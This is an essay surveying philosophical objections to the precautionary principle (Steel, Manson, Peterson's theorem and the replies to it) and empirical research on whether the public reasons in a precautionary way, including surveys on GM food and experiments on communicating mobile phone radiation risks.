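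Steel's own answer is the consistency test, under which a precaution must not be forbidden by the rule that justifies it. Suppose a health ministry decides to stop anything that could plausibly kill 1,000 people. The pesticide could plausibly kill 2,000 through cancer, but banning it could plausibly let malaria kill 10,000. The rule forbids both the pesticide and the ban, so the ban fails the test. The ministry could look for a narrower precaution, such as forbidding farmers to spray the chemical on crops while letting health workers spray it inside houses. This would pass if it kept the plausible deaths from cancer and from malaria each below 1,000. The ministry could also raise its limit to 5,000. The rule would then forbid only the ban, and precaution would favour keeping the pesticide.

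Sometimes no version of the rule avoids contradiction. If the pesticide and the ban could plausibly do similar harm, the evidence is equally good on both sides and no narrower measure is available, then any rule that rules out the pesticide also rules out the ban. Steel accepts that the principle can't justify a precaution in such a case. The ministry then avoids the contradiction but has to decide on other grounds.

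### Any conceivable catastrophe

Sunstein's argument depends on a real danger on each side, but the philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that an imaginary one can be enough. He criticizes what he calls the "catastrophe principle", which, as Turner and Hartzell describe it, requires a remedy whenever an activity could conceivably lead to catastrophe, even without further evidence. Manson objects that the remedy could always conceivably lead to catastrophe too.

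The objection parallels a reply to Blaise Pascal, who argued that the mere possibility of eternal punishment for unbelief is reason enough to become a Christian. His critics answered that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe in order to be safe. In the same way, a genetically modified crop could conceivably start a plague that kills everyone, and banning the crop could conceivably prevent the discovery that would have stopped such a plague. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both growing the crop and banning it.

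Assuming the worst also makes it hard to tell a likely danger from an unlikely one. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik imagines two new pesticides, each tested in a single preliminary study. One looks very likely to cause cancer and the other shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumes the worst about both must try as hard to restrict the second as the first. In another example, a paper mill could stop using chlorine, which produces the potent carcinogen dioxin, and switch to an untested bleach that works as well and costs no more. The new bleach is probably safer, but a regulator who assumes the worst can't recommend it. Tomasik directs these examples at popular, oversimplified versions of the principle.

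Defenders reply that a threat must be scientifically plausible before it counts. The malaria story meets this standard because the pesticide kills the mosquitoes that carry the disease. The story about the undiscovered cure for a plague has no scientific support. David Resnik adds that a plausible threat need not be probable. Scientists might take a possible mechanism seriously while being almost certain that the harm will never happen.

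The standard is hard to set. If it is too low, Manson's objection applies again, and if it is too high, as Turner and Hartzell point out, the principle no longer covers the uncertain cases it was meant for. Scientists can say whether a mechanism fits what they know, but they have no special authority on how to balance false alarms against missed harms.

When no law has set the standard, the parties to a dispute propose their own. In 2001, as Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar recount, Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to act against a British decision that let two nuclear plants release waste into the Irish Sea. Ireland invoked the precautionary principle and argued that even low doses could harm living things, because the material stays radioactive for so long. Britain replied that the principle applies only where there are "reasonable grounds for concern",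 and that Ireland had not shown any. The tribunal's order did not mention the principle, and most of the judges agreed with Britain that there was too little proof of serious harm. Two judges did discuss the principle. Alberto Székely complained that the tribunal had given Britain the benefit of the doubt, and Rüdiger Wolfrum described the principle as requiring a state to prove that its activity would do no harm. Wolfrum's standard is very different from Britain's, and the tribunal didn't choose between them.

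### Peterson's theorem

Martin Peterson, who had earlier proposed striking out every option with any chance of disaster, came to think that the principle can't guide choices at all. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proves two theorems to that effect. He doesn't claim that the principle contradicts itself. His claim is that nobody can follow it while meeting other requirements that any reasonable decision-maker should accept. Stewart's proof, about a rule that treats options with equal chances of catastrophe as tied, extends the first theorem. The second is harder to escape, and it uses four conditions:

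- *Precaution*: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other. This applies only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad and their likelihoods are not negligible.
- *Compensation*, which Peterson calls the Archimedean condition: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
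- *Dominance*: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, don't prefer the other.
- *Ordering*: rank all the acts consistently, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

"Fatal" here means bad enough to trigger the principle, whether or not anyone dies. Peterson's argument needs only a ranking of likelihoods, but invented percentages make it easier to see how the conditions conflict. Suppose a chemical plant can operate in four ways, and a difference of one percentage point in the chance of a fatal explosion is enough for Precaution to apply.

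| Plan | Large benefit | Small benefit | Fatal explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 50.4% | 9.6% |
| C | 30% | 60.8% | 9.2% |
| D | 20% | 71.2% | 8.8% |

Moving from A to B makes the large benefit less likely. Compensation implies that some cut in the chance of an explosion makes up for this, and we can suppose that 0.4 points is exactly enough. A and B are then equally good. If the same holds for the next two steps, B is as good as C and C is as good as D, so Ordering implies that A is as good as D. But an explosion is 1.2 points less likely under D than under A, so Precaution implies that D is better than A, which contradicts their being equally good.

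Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, reaches a similar result with fewer and weaker conditions. He shows that a rule that overlooks small differences in the risk of catastrophe, as this one does, ranks options inconsistently if it also allows even limited trade-offs between that risk and ordinary benefits. A regulator who instead ignored any risk of catastrophe below a fixed threshold would rank options consistently, but she could no longer assess one product or region at a time. The risk from each of ten pesticides might fall below the threshold while their combined risk exceeded it. This is a form of the scope problem, in which the principle gives opposite advice about a single choice and the series it belongs to. To avoid it, she would have to evaluate, all at once, every policy she will ever consider, which is impossible.

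### Which condition to give up

The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts that Peterson's proof is valid but disputes its premises. One of his objections is that Precaution, as Peterson states it, ranks acts only by the probability of their most likely fatal outcome. He imagines a leak at a nuclear power plant that a team could repair in two ways. To use invented numbers, suppose that the first repair would kill the team if the leak were any of eight types, each with a 6% chance, while the second would kill them only if it were one other type, with a 15% chance. Under Peterson's rule, the first repair is preferable because 6% is less than 15%, even though that repair has a 48% chance overall of killing the team.

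Peterson replied that grouping the eight types gives a better description of the problem. Boyer-Kassem answered that Peterson hadn't explained why it was better, and that the eight types might differ in ways that make it unclear which to group. He suspects that a rule that took every fatal outcome into account would be coherent. Such a rule would certainly handle the leak better, but the chemical plant has only one fatal outcome, so a rule that simply added up the chances of death would still rank D above A, and the contradiction would remain.

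His objection to Compensation is more important. On Peterson's own account, the point of the principle is that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if that means giving up an enormous benefit. Compensation assumes that fatal outcomes can always be traded off against ordinary ones at some rate. Anyone who accepts the principle in this sense has already rejected Compensation, so the theorem doesn't show that they are inconsistent. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, maintains his conclusion but admits that the intuition behind Compensation conflicts with the principle. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, concludes that the theorem shows only where the principle departs from cost-benefit analysis. He thinks that whether to accept Compensation is a question about values rather than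 rationality.

This is a good reply, but it has a serious drawback. Suppose a fifth plan for the plant had a 10% chance of a fatal explosion and a 90% chance of ending malaria for good. A regulator who keeps Precaution and drops Compensation would have to prefer plan D, which will most likely yield a small benefit and still has an 8.8% chance of an explosion. Few people would accept that choice unless the explosion threatened something on the scale of human extinction.

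Less drastic ways to avoid the conflict are hard to find. Steel objects that without numerical probabilities nobody can say which change exactly makes up for another, but Stefánsson designed his weaker conditions to meet that objection. Saying that some outcomes, such as deaths and profits, can't be compared isn't enough either, because Stewart proves that a similar conflict arises even when many outcomes are incomparable and a much weaker form of Compensation replaces Peterson's. The theorems don't apply if the regulator can't say that any outcome is more likely than another, but Stefánsson thinks people are almost never that ignorant.

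Under Gardiner's conditions for maximin, people lose much less by refusing extra gains that carry a greater risk of catastrophe, because one condition is that they care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum. The plan that might end malaria doesn't meet this condition, so Gardiner's rule wouldn't require anyone to reject it.

### Vagueness

Turner and Hartzell argue that the principle is plausible only because it is vague. They try to make the Wingspread wording more precise, and each change creates a new problem. If everyone who contributes to a risky activity must take precautions, the duty may fall on shoppers who buy genetically modified food without knowing it. If people must take the most effective precautions, they could almost always do more. If they only have to take the most cost-effective ones, somebody has to work out the costs and causes that were uncertain in the first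 place. The less evidence it takes to trigger the principle, the less officials will know about which precaution would work.

The principle might still help unite people who care about the environment and future generations, as Turner and Hartzell allow. But Grellette, Ramsay and Roberts argue in *How the Precautionary Principle Hinders Regulatory Engagement* that the apparent agreement does harm. Regulators, companies and activists can all invoke the principle while making different judgements about what counts as damage and how much is too much, often without stating or even noticing them. In the Irish Sea case, Britain could accept the principle and still oppose Ireland by interpreting its trigger differently.

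Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar answer that each political community should settle these questions for itself. They start from a moral argument by Petrenko and McArthur, who compare imposing a serious risk on people without their consent to playing Russian roulette with someone else's head, which is wrong however small the chance of firing a bullet. But a government that followed this strictly would have to ban cars, which endanger thousands of people who never agreed to the risk. Governments allow cars because making traffic completely safe would cost too much. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar therefore treat the precautionary principle as a political requirement to reconcile the duty not to impose risks with a community's other aims. For example, a country suffering from famine may reasonably accept risks in its food that a rich country would refuse.

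To make this usable, they propose a standard form of argument. Anyone who wants a precaution against a technology or practice must establish that:

1. it has a valuable purpose, which it can achieve;
2. it is scientifically plausible that it would cause some damage;
3. the damage would be significant;
4. there is no morally acceptable situation in which the potential victims, knowing the facts, would agree to the risk;
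5. if the damage happened, the benefits would not make up for it.

If all five hold, the government must use an alternative that achieves the same purpose without imposing the risk. If there isn't one, it must require measures that reduce the damage to an acceptable level. If no such measures exist, it must ban the technology until new evidence justifies reconsidering the ban. This proposal is a draft for each community to debate and amend.

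It would have made the Irish Sea hearings clearer. The judges could have asked whether harm from the waste was scientifically plausible, without requiring either country to prove how likely it was, and Britain could have argued openly that any harm would be too small to matter. The authors say this would avoid the usual debate about the burden of proof. In practice it would settle that debate mostly in the defendant's favour. Ireland would have had to argue for all five premises and for a remedy, although a plausible mechanism would have been enough for the second premise.

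Their other claims for the scheme are weaker. They say it can't produce contradictory conclusions because it is a valid form of argument, but the pesticide example suggests that it can. Suppose experts expect the pesticide to prevent 10,000 deaths from malaria, but think it could plausibly cause 20,000 from cancer. They expect a ban to prevent 1,000 deaths from cancer, but think it could plausibly cause 30,000 from malaria. For both the pesticide and the ban, the possible damage is greater than the expected benefit, so the fifth premise holds. If the other premises hold too, and there are no alternatives or safeguards, the scheme forbids both.

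The authors try to block this kind of reversal with the first premise, arguing that anyone who invokes the principle against a climate policy must begin by admitting that the policy would do some good. But an opponent of the pesticide ban can readily admit that the ban would prevent some cancers. Adding Steel's consistency test would solve the problem more directly, because it rules out a ban that the same argument condemns.

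The scheme answers the charge that the principle hides disagreements, since each side has to say which premise it disputes. But it doesn't settle how to weigh the damage to one group against the benefit to another. The authors suggest asking whether a benefit to society in general, including the victims, could compensate for the damage to the victims. That is open to the same objection as expected value, that it ignores who gains and who loses.

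### What survives

The rules that Sunstein and Manson attack, which forbid every possible harm or every conceivable catastrophe, can't be fixed. The Rio wording survives all four objections if governments treat it as a limit on which arguments they may use. It then doesn't tell them which act to choose, so it can't forbid every act, and Peterson's theorem doesn't apply to it. Governments still have to decide what counts as "serious" damage. But on any definition, an official breaks the rule if their only argument for delay is that nobody has proved the danger. Rules about evidence also survive when they are specific, like the safety margins in toxicology. Peterson himself accepts that the principle can guide what decision-makers believe.

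Among the rules for choosing acts, Steel's proportional version avoids both paralysis and Manson's objection. It is also precise enough to use once officials state how much harm and evidence trigger it. Peterson's theorem still applies to it, because Steel accepts that his version implies Precaution. He told Stefánsson that he takes the newer theorems to show which other principles he must reject.

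Gardiner's restricted rule is the easiest to defend against all four objections, provided that someone specifies which outcomes are unacceptable and which are realistic. Sunstein, like Steel, objects that such rules cover only easy cases, and the pesticide example partly supports them. In a country with no malaria and a cheap substitute, people lose little by giving up the chemical, so the rule could support a ban if the danger was grave enough. Where malaria is common, people would lose a great deal, so the rule does not apply.

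## Do people reason in a precautionary way about uncertain technologies?

Most people haven't heard of Gardiner's conditions or Steel's consistency test, but they might still reason along similar lines. People oppose technologies for many reasons unrelated to uncertainty, so public objections to a new crop or power plant aren't enough to show precautionary reasoning, though commentators often assume they are.

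### What would count as precaution

People reason in a precautionary way if they want tighter limits on a technology because scientists understand its dangers poorly. They may also give extra weight to irreversible harm, or want evidence that a product is safe before it goes on sale.

Suppose decades of records show that a sweetener gives one user in 10,000 a serious allergic reaction. Toxicologists' best estimate for a new sweetener is also one in 10,000, but they admit that the true figure could be close to zero or many times higher. Someone who simply dislikes risk has as much reason to avoid one as the other, but someone who reasons in a precautionary way will be warier of the new one, at least until better tests are available.

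The economist Daniel Ellsberg isolated this aversion to unknown odds in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether they are betting on red or on black. The second urn can't be short of both colours, so the uncertainty itself must be putting them off.

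With real technologies, the best clue to a person's reasoning is what would change her mind.

| Why she wants the technology restricted | What should change her mind |
|---|---|
| Precaution | Good evidence that it is safe |
| Fear | Getting used to it, with or without new evidence |
| General risk aversion | A lower chance of harm, however shaky the estimate |
| Distrust | Different people in charge of it |

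Most people probably have several of these reasons at once. Distrust is the hardest to separate from precaution, because anyone who doubts a company's honesty has reason to doubt its safety tests too.

Weber and Ancker (2010), in *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe*, review research showing that a person's willingness to gamble doesn't predict the risks they take with their health, investments or hobbies. When people behave differently, it is usually because they disagree about how dangerous something is. Entrepreneurs, for instance, like risk no more than other business people do, but they are too optimistic about their chances. Governments are also inconsistent. European governments have been stricter about genetically modified food, and American ones about new drugs and teenage drinking. A nation that rejects one technology may therefore do so only because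 it sees more danger in it, and may readily accept another.

### What people tell interviewers

Surveys rarely ask about the precautionary principle directly. A 1999 Norwegian survey did, by making people choose between two statements. *Precaution in public* (Luján and Todt, 2007) reports that 70% chose the precautionary one and 8% chose the one saying that restrictions should wait for clear scientific proof of harm.

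Luján and Todt analysed a similar survey in Spain, where interviewers questioned about 3,000 people face to face in September and October 2004. This time people gave an opinion on each statement separately. Most (73%) agreed that caution is needed as long as a new technology's consequences "are not well known", with controls on its use to protect health and the environment, while 6% disagreed. Fewer (41%) agreed that it is wrong to restrict new technologies if science has not proved that they can cause severe harm, and 25% disagreed.

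The statements seem to conflict, yet 33% of the sample agreed with both. Luján and Todt interpret these people as moderates who accept precaution as long as there is some scientific reason for concern, which is roughly the European Commission's position. They count the 23% who accepted the first statement and rejected the second as supporters of a stricter principle. They rule out confusion as the reason for agreeing with both because few people answered "don't know". But some people agree with almost anything an interviewer reads out, and they seldom answer "don't know" either, so the survey can't distinguish them from true moderates.

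A safer comparison leaves out everyone who agreed with both statements. It sets the 23% who clearly favoured precaution against the 3% who took the opposite view, a ratio of about seven to one. In the Norwegian survey, which did not allow people to agree with both, the ratio was about nine to one. The two surveys therefore match fairly well, although their headline figures for the opposing view, 41% and 8%, differ widely.

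Distrust of industry and politics may explain the support. In Spain, only 43% of people trusted private companies and 26% trusted political organisations, and 53% thought that whoever pays for research can influence its conclusions. Distrust of scientists doesn't explain it, since 85% trusted scientists on questions about science and technology, and 70% would leave decisions about them to experts. Lack of education doesn't explain it either. The cautious statement had the agreement of 85% of graduates and 54% of people who had not finished primary school, but most of that gap comes from the third of the less educated group who answered "don't know". Among people who gave an opinion, agreement was between 80% and 88% at every level of education.

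The Spanish statement was also easy to accept, because "caution" and "control" could mean a warning label or an extra inspection. Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, used a much stricter wording in *Science and Technology* in 2010. People said whether they agreed that development of a technology with uncertain and poorly understood risks "should be stopped even if benefits are expected". Across the EU, 49% agreed and 22% disagreed. Among the countries surveyed, agreement ranged from 66% in France to 34% in Iceland.

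In Norway, 40% disagreed, although only 8% had rejected precaution in 1999. The surveys were eleven years apart, but the change in wording probably explains more of the difference. Many people who want controls on an uncertain technology don't want to stop it. In the three-option case, they would choose release with safeguards.

The next question in the 2010 survey leaned the other way, asking whether people could "miss out on technological progress" by attaching too much importance to poorly understood risks. 52% agreed, including 73% of Norwegians. A person can consistently agree with both statements if she thinks that stopping means losing some progress but is worth it. But either figure alone could have been reported as the European view. Psychologists call the effect of wording on people's answers a framing effect. Weber and Ancker cite the standard example, in which people make different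 choices about a treatment depending on whether they hear that 10 patients in 100 will die or that 90 will survive.

The most recent survey in the series, Eurobarometer's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025), did not repeat the question about stopping development, but it did ask whether science makes our ways of life change too fast. Agreement was 55% in 1992, 60% in 2005, 57% in 2021 and 63% in 2024, although the EU gained many members over that period. In 2024, 54% also wanted governments to regulate science and technology tightly, while 44% would let them operate freely in the marketplace. These answers suggest unease, but not necessarily precaution, because someone can know exactly what a technology will do and still think it is arriving too quickly. Hostility to science explains them even less well, since 83% in the same survey considered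 its overall influence positive.

The direct questions from Norway, Spain and the 2010 Eurobarometer give better evidence of precaution because they mention uncertainty or lack of proof. They show that many people endorse a precautionary rule when an interviewer reads one out. They don't show that uncertainty itself makes people cautious, because none of the surveys asked about an equally dangerous technology whose risks were well known. The surveys also didn't compare reversible with irreversible damage.

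### Dread and unfamiliarity

From the late 1970s, the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied why people worry more about some hazards than others. Many people fear flying more than driving, for example, although driving kills far more people. The researchers asked volunteers to rate hazards on qualities such as how new they were and whether people chose to be exposed to them.

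Weber and Ancker explain that these ratings reduce to two main factors. One is dread, which is high for hazards that could kill many people suddenly and that provoke a gut reaction. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, when its effects take time to appear, or when people can't detect it. Carbon monoxide is frightening partly because nobody can see or smell it. Researchers have found the same two factors in countries including France, Hungary, Japan and the Soviet Union, although ratings of particular hazards differ between countries. Japanese students rated nuclear hazards as old and well known, while American students didn't.

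The two factors resemble the two conditions that trigger the principle. Dread roughly matches how bad the harm could be, and unfamiliarity matches how little anyone knows about it. If people reasoned in a precautionary way, they should want stricter regulation of unfamiliar hazards. However, Slovic reported in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that dread was the factor most closely tied to how strictly people wanted a hazard regulated. This suggests that people respond mainly to how bad an outcome would be, which is only one of the principle's two conditions and applies equally to hazards that scientists understand well.

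Slovic called the public's idea of risk "much richer" than that of experts, who mostly counted deaths, and he did not think the public was simply making mistakes. People also care, for example, whether those in danger chose to be exposed. This concern is close to the principle that a risk is acceptable only if the people who bear it have agreed to it, and it can justify restricting a hazard even when its probability is known.

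### Sunstein's five explanations

Cass Sunstein thinks people miss the contradictions in the strong precautionary principle because they focus on one danger at a time. He gives five reasons for this narrow focus, and the evidence for them varies.

People are loss averse, meaning they dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave mugs to some participants. The owners wanted about $7 to part with a mug, while people without one valued it at about $3. The public may similarly treat harm from a new technology as a loss and its missed benefits as forgone gains. But loss aversion doesn't always produce caution. Weber and Ancker note that when every option looks like a loss, people tend to gamble to avoid it. A patient with a fatal illness, for example, may well prefer an untested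 drug.

People judge a danger to be more likely if they can easily recall a case of it. Sunstein's example is that Canadians worried more about SARS, a respiratory disease that broke out in Toronto in 2003, while Americans worried more about terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. A study done after a campaign about heroin in Hong Kong found that students there rated illegal drugs as more hazardous than American students did. Ease of recall could explain these differences, but the groups also differed in many other ways.

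When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people give little weight to how likely it is, a tendency known as probability neglect. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked students what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. The median to avoid losing $20 was $1 for a 1% chance of the loss and $18 for a 99% chance. The students who imagined the shock behaved rather like they were following maximin, even though the experimenters had told them the probabilities.

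Many people assume that natural things are safer than artificial ones. Slovic's research partly supports this, since people can see a hazard as riskier because it is man-made. This assumption could also explain European hostility to genetically modified food. Weber and Ancker object that Americans eat the same products, so anyone who offers this explanation would also have to say why Americans don't find them equally unnatural.

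**Blindness to side effects.** People who set out to fix one problem overlook the others they may cause. Sunstein draws on the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, whose *The Logic of Failure* (1996) describes computer simulations in which volunteers tried to improve life in an imaginary African region. Typically, they provided more food and better medical care, the population soared, and famine followed. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, half of Europeans agreed that too much concern about risk could slow progress when a question mentioned it, which suggests that people do not entirely overlook the side effects of precaution. They may think of them less often when nobody prompts them.

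Four of these mechanisms would make people cautious whether or not scientists understood the danger. The belief that nature is benign comes closer to precaution, because natural things have usually been around longer and people know more about their effects. But arsenic is natural, and someone who took evidence seriously would worry more about it than about a well-tested artificial sweetener. The experiments show that these mechanisms exist, but not how much each contributes to opinion about a real technology, because the mug experiments, for example, didn't ask volunteers about technologies such as power plants.

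### Genetically modified food

Genetically modified food is a good test because researchers have studied attitudes to it with several methods. In Eurobarometer's *Europeans, Science & Technology*, a 2005 survey, 54% of EU citizens agreed that such food was dangerous, 14% disagreed and 23% took neither side. Agreement ranged from 30% in the Netherlands to 88% in Cyprus, although people in every country had the same science to consult.

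Europeans did not fear biotechnology in general. A 2005 survey of 25,000 people, covered by BioWorld, concluded that the public is not averse to risk when an innovation promises tangible benefits. Modified crops were the exception, and people saw them as useless, risky and morally unacceptable. Gaskell, Stares and colleagues surveyed about 30,800 people for *Europeans and biotechnology in 2010* (2010). According to a summary on Nanowerk, opponents of modified food outnumbered supporters by three to one. Safety was the main concern, followed by the lack of benefits and a feeling that the food was unnatural.

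The lack of benefits matters a good deal here. If a genetically modified tomato is no cheaper or tastier than an ordinary one, even a tiny chance of harm is a reason not to buy it. A shopper who thinks this way is comparing expected values and does not need a precautionary principle to reject the tomato.

The 2010 survey also counts against the idea that people object to GM food mainly because it is unfamiliar. *More Europeans opposed to GM food*, a campaigners' note on the results, reports that 63% of people who had heard of it worried about its effects on health, compared with 44% of those who hadn't, perhaps because most of what the first group had heard was warnings.

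**Absolute opposition in the United States.** In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed Americans online and found that 64% opposed genetically modified food. Of these opponents, 71% (about 45% of the whole sample) agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". People who were easily disgusted were more likely to take this position.

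Taken literally, these answers are not precautionary, because someone who opposes modified food for its uncertain risks should object less if those risks turn out to be minor, and these people said they wouldn't. But they may not have meant it quite so literally. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that people who express absolute values of this kind often admit exceptions when asked to think of counterexamples. Some respondents may also have doubted that the risks could ever be minor, and used the question to express strong disapproval.

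**Fear or disgust?** Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, doubted that disgust was the cause, because people often call something "disgusting" when they merely dislike it. They asked 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania about seven unpleasant events, such as stepping on dog mess or seeing a cockroach, in two sessions three weeks apart. In one session the students rated how disgusting each event was. In the other they rated more specific reactions, including nausea, gagging, feeling "creeped out" and wanting to run away. Three weeks after the second session, they filled in a seemingly unrelated political survey, which asked how far they supported restrictions on genetically modified food, nuclear power and stem cell research, however great the benefits or minor the risks.

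Students who found the events more "disgusting" were somewhat more opposed to modified food, with a correlation of 0.25 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This agrees with the earlier study. The correlation was also 0.25 for feeling creeped out, but only 0.03 for nausea, gagging and loss of appetite, the physical signs of disgust. The pattern was much the same for the three technologies combined, including nuclear power, which is not a food. Royzman and colleagues conclude that fear, not disgust, lies behind absolute opposition.

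Opposition to modified food was correlated with feeling "creeped out", but had practically no correlation with wanting to run away. Since both are signs of fear, "fear" is too broad a word for the finding. When the researchers checked what "creeped out" meant to 42 of the students, most associated it with nervousness about a possible threat rather than a certain danger. This makes the result more relevant to precaution, because the feeling is a response to uncertainty. It is still only a feeling, though, and the students who had it favoured restrictions even where the risks were minor. The relationship is also weak, as a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the differences between the students. Concern for moral purity was more closely related to their opposition, at 0.35.

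People can explain their views at greater length in focus groups than in questionnaires. The EU-funded project Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe (PABE) held 55 focus groups in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues published the results in 2001. They also interviewed officials, scientists and company staff, many of whom believed that the public was demanding zero risk.

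Participants in the focus groups knew that their daily lives were full of risks, which they had to balance against each other and against benefits. They assumed that a new technology would have some effects nobody had foreseen, and they were angry that officials and companies seemed unwilling to admit this. They wanted to know why anyone needed genetically modified food, who would profit from it, who had studied the long-term and irreversible effects, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. Many mentioned "mad cow disease", which British ministers had for years described as no danger to people. Participants thought institutions normally behaved this way.

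PABE is the best evidence that ordinary people can reason in a precautionary way. Participants raised ignorance and irreversibility in their own words, and they wanted somebody to investigate before the products reached the shops. The study can't show how common such reasoning is, because focus groups are small, their members influence one another, and the researchers decide which remarks to emphasise.

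Distrust was clearly part of it too, but the participants' reason for distrust bears directly on the evidence. If officials have given false reassurance before, a new reassurance from them is weaker evidence of safety and leaves more uncertainty. A critic could object that the participants would have accepted the same food from people they trusted, so uncertainty was not the real issue. That objection has more force against someone who would dismiss an independent study as readily as a company's own. Half of the Europeans in the 2024 Eurobarometer agreed that scientists' dependence on industry money means that people can no longer trust them to tell the truth about controversial issues. It is hard to say what evidence of safety would satisfy these respondents.

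Attitudes to other kinds of biotechnology look more like a demand for safeguards. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Europeans Want Regulation for Biotech* reports that full approval of research on embryonic stem cells fell from 23% in 2005 to 12% in 2010, while approval on condition of strict laws rose from 36% to 51%. Nanowerk's summary reports a similar view of synthetic biology, the design of new organisms. Europeans wanted precaution and special regulations but showed no overwhelming support for a ban. Some of them surely had moral limits in mind as well as safety. Still, a precautionary person would give conditional approval to a promising technology with uncertain risks, unless the strict laws themselves convinced her that there was something to fear. Experimenters have tested that possibility.

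## Do official precautions reassure people or alarm them?

A council that keeps mobile phone masts away from schools may hope to calm worried parents. The parents could conclude that somebody is looking after their children, trust the council more and worry less. Or they could conclude that the council wouldn't have acted unless masts were dangerous, and worry more. Böhmert (2018), in *The Public's Reactions to Precaution*, notes that officials have taken precautions over mobile phones partly to reduce public concern.

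Psychologists have tested the two predictions on the radio-frequency electromagnetic fields that phones, masts and wireless routers emit. The international commission that recommends exposure limits sees no conclusive evidence of harm below those limits. But in 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the fields from mobile phones as "possibly carcinogenic". Many health authorities therefore recommend simple precautions, such as using a headset. Böhmert cites a Dutch survey of 35 countries, in which the authorities in 20 gave such advice.

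### Two experiments in Innsbruck

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, knew of no earlier test when they ran theirs. In October 2003 they gave 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck a short text about "electrosmog", a popular name for these fields. Everyone read that there was a debate about the risks and that the international commission considered current limits adequate. One group read nothing about precautions. Each of the other three groups also read one of the following:

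- the commission recommends keeping exposure from mobile phones as low as possible;
- many local communities want no masts near places such as nurseries, schools and hospitals;
- Switzerland has made its limits ten times stricter where people spend long periods.

Participants then rated how threatened they felt, from 1 to 7. All three groups that read about a precaution felt more threatened than the group that didn't, although the difference for the commission's recommendation fell just short of statistical significance. The published statistics imply that the precautions explained about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Before reading the texts, the groups had given similar ratings to nuclear power, smoking and four other hazards, so one group is unlikely to have contained more worriers.

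The second experiment, in March 2004, involved 84 people from the same university. This time the precaution was that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts go. People who read about it felt slightly more threatened, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. They also had less trust that public health was protected, and reading about the precaution explained about 6% of the variation in that trust.

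The result on trust is fragile because the sample was small and the wording presented local authorities as disagreeing with the international commission. Seeing authorities disagree gives people a reason to trust the system less, whatever the disagreement is about. Böhmert describes a later experiment with 639 students in Switzerland, in which reading about precautions had no effect on trust.

In both experiments, half the participants also read that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was sufficient. This sentence made no difference to their answers, although people worried more when they read that somebody was taking precautions. The surveys in Norway and Spain couldn't show whether uncertainty itself makes people cautious, and these experiments test that more directly. Wiedemann and Schütz suspect that one sentence was too weak to have an effect,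 which is plausible because everyone had already read that the risks were under debate.

### A small effect that comes and goes

*A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2019) pooled the experiments on precautionary information. On average, this information raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.16 standard deviations and of masts by 0.17. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person who has read about precautions will be more worried than a randomly chosen person who hasn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the information made no difference.

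The average doesn't show how much the effect varies between countries. In *When precaution creates misunderstandings*, Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013) ran the same experiment with 3,902 students in nine countries, and the results differed by country. They found only partial support for the idea that precautions alarm people, and none for the idea that precautions reassure them. With that many participants, they would probably have noticed if reassurance were common.

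Official precautions reassure some people. In 2004, interviewers asked people in Britain about a government leaflet on mobile phones. For each precaution in it, 40% to 50% said the advice made them more concerned, while 20% to 30% said it made them less concerned. In British focus groups, the government's approach tended to reassure people who had given the subject little thought, while people who were already worried tended to worry about the precautions too.

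A 2011 experiment by Cousin and Siegrist suggests that precautions may not be what alarms people. Participants became more concerned about mobile phones after reading a brochure about radiation, whether or not it recommended precautions. Perhaps any leaflet would raise concern by making people think about a hazard they normally ignore. But Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, found no such effect among 1,717 Australians. Participants rated the danger similarly whether they had read nothing, a text saying that the limits were safe, or that text with precautionary advice added.

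The most recent experiments also found little alarm. Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025), in *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, gave 727 Germans and 721 Greeks information about mobile phone radiation, with or without tips such as keeping calls short. The tips didn't significantly change how worried people felt in either country, and they didn't reduce trust. They did raise one rating in Germany, where people who had read the tips judged phones more dangerous for someone who takes no precautions (an average of 3.56 out of 7, compared with 3.21 for the rest). That increase doesn't suggest panic, since anyone who learns that a headset reduces exposure may reasonably think it a little riskier to go without one.

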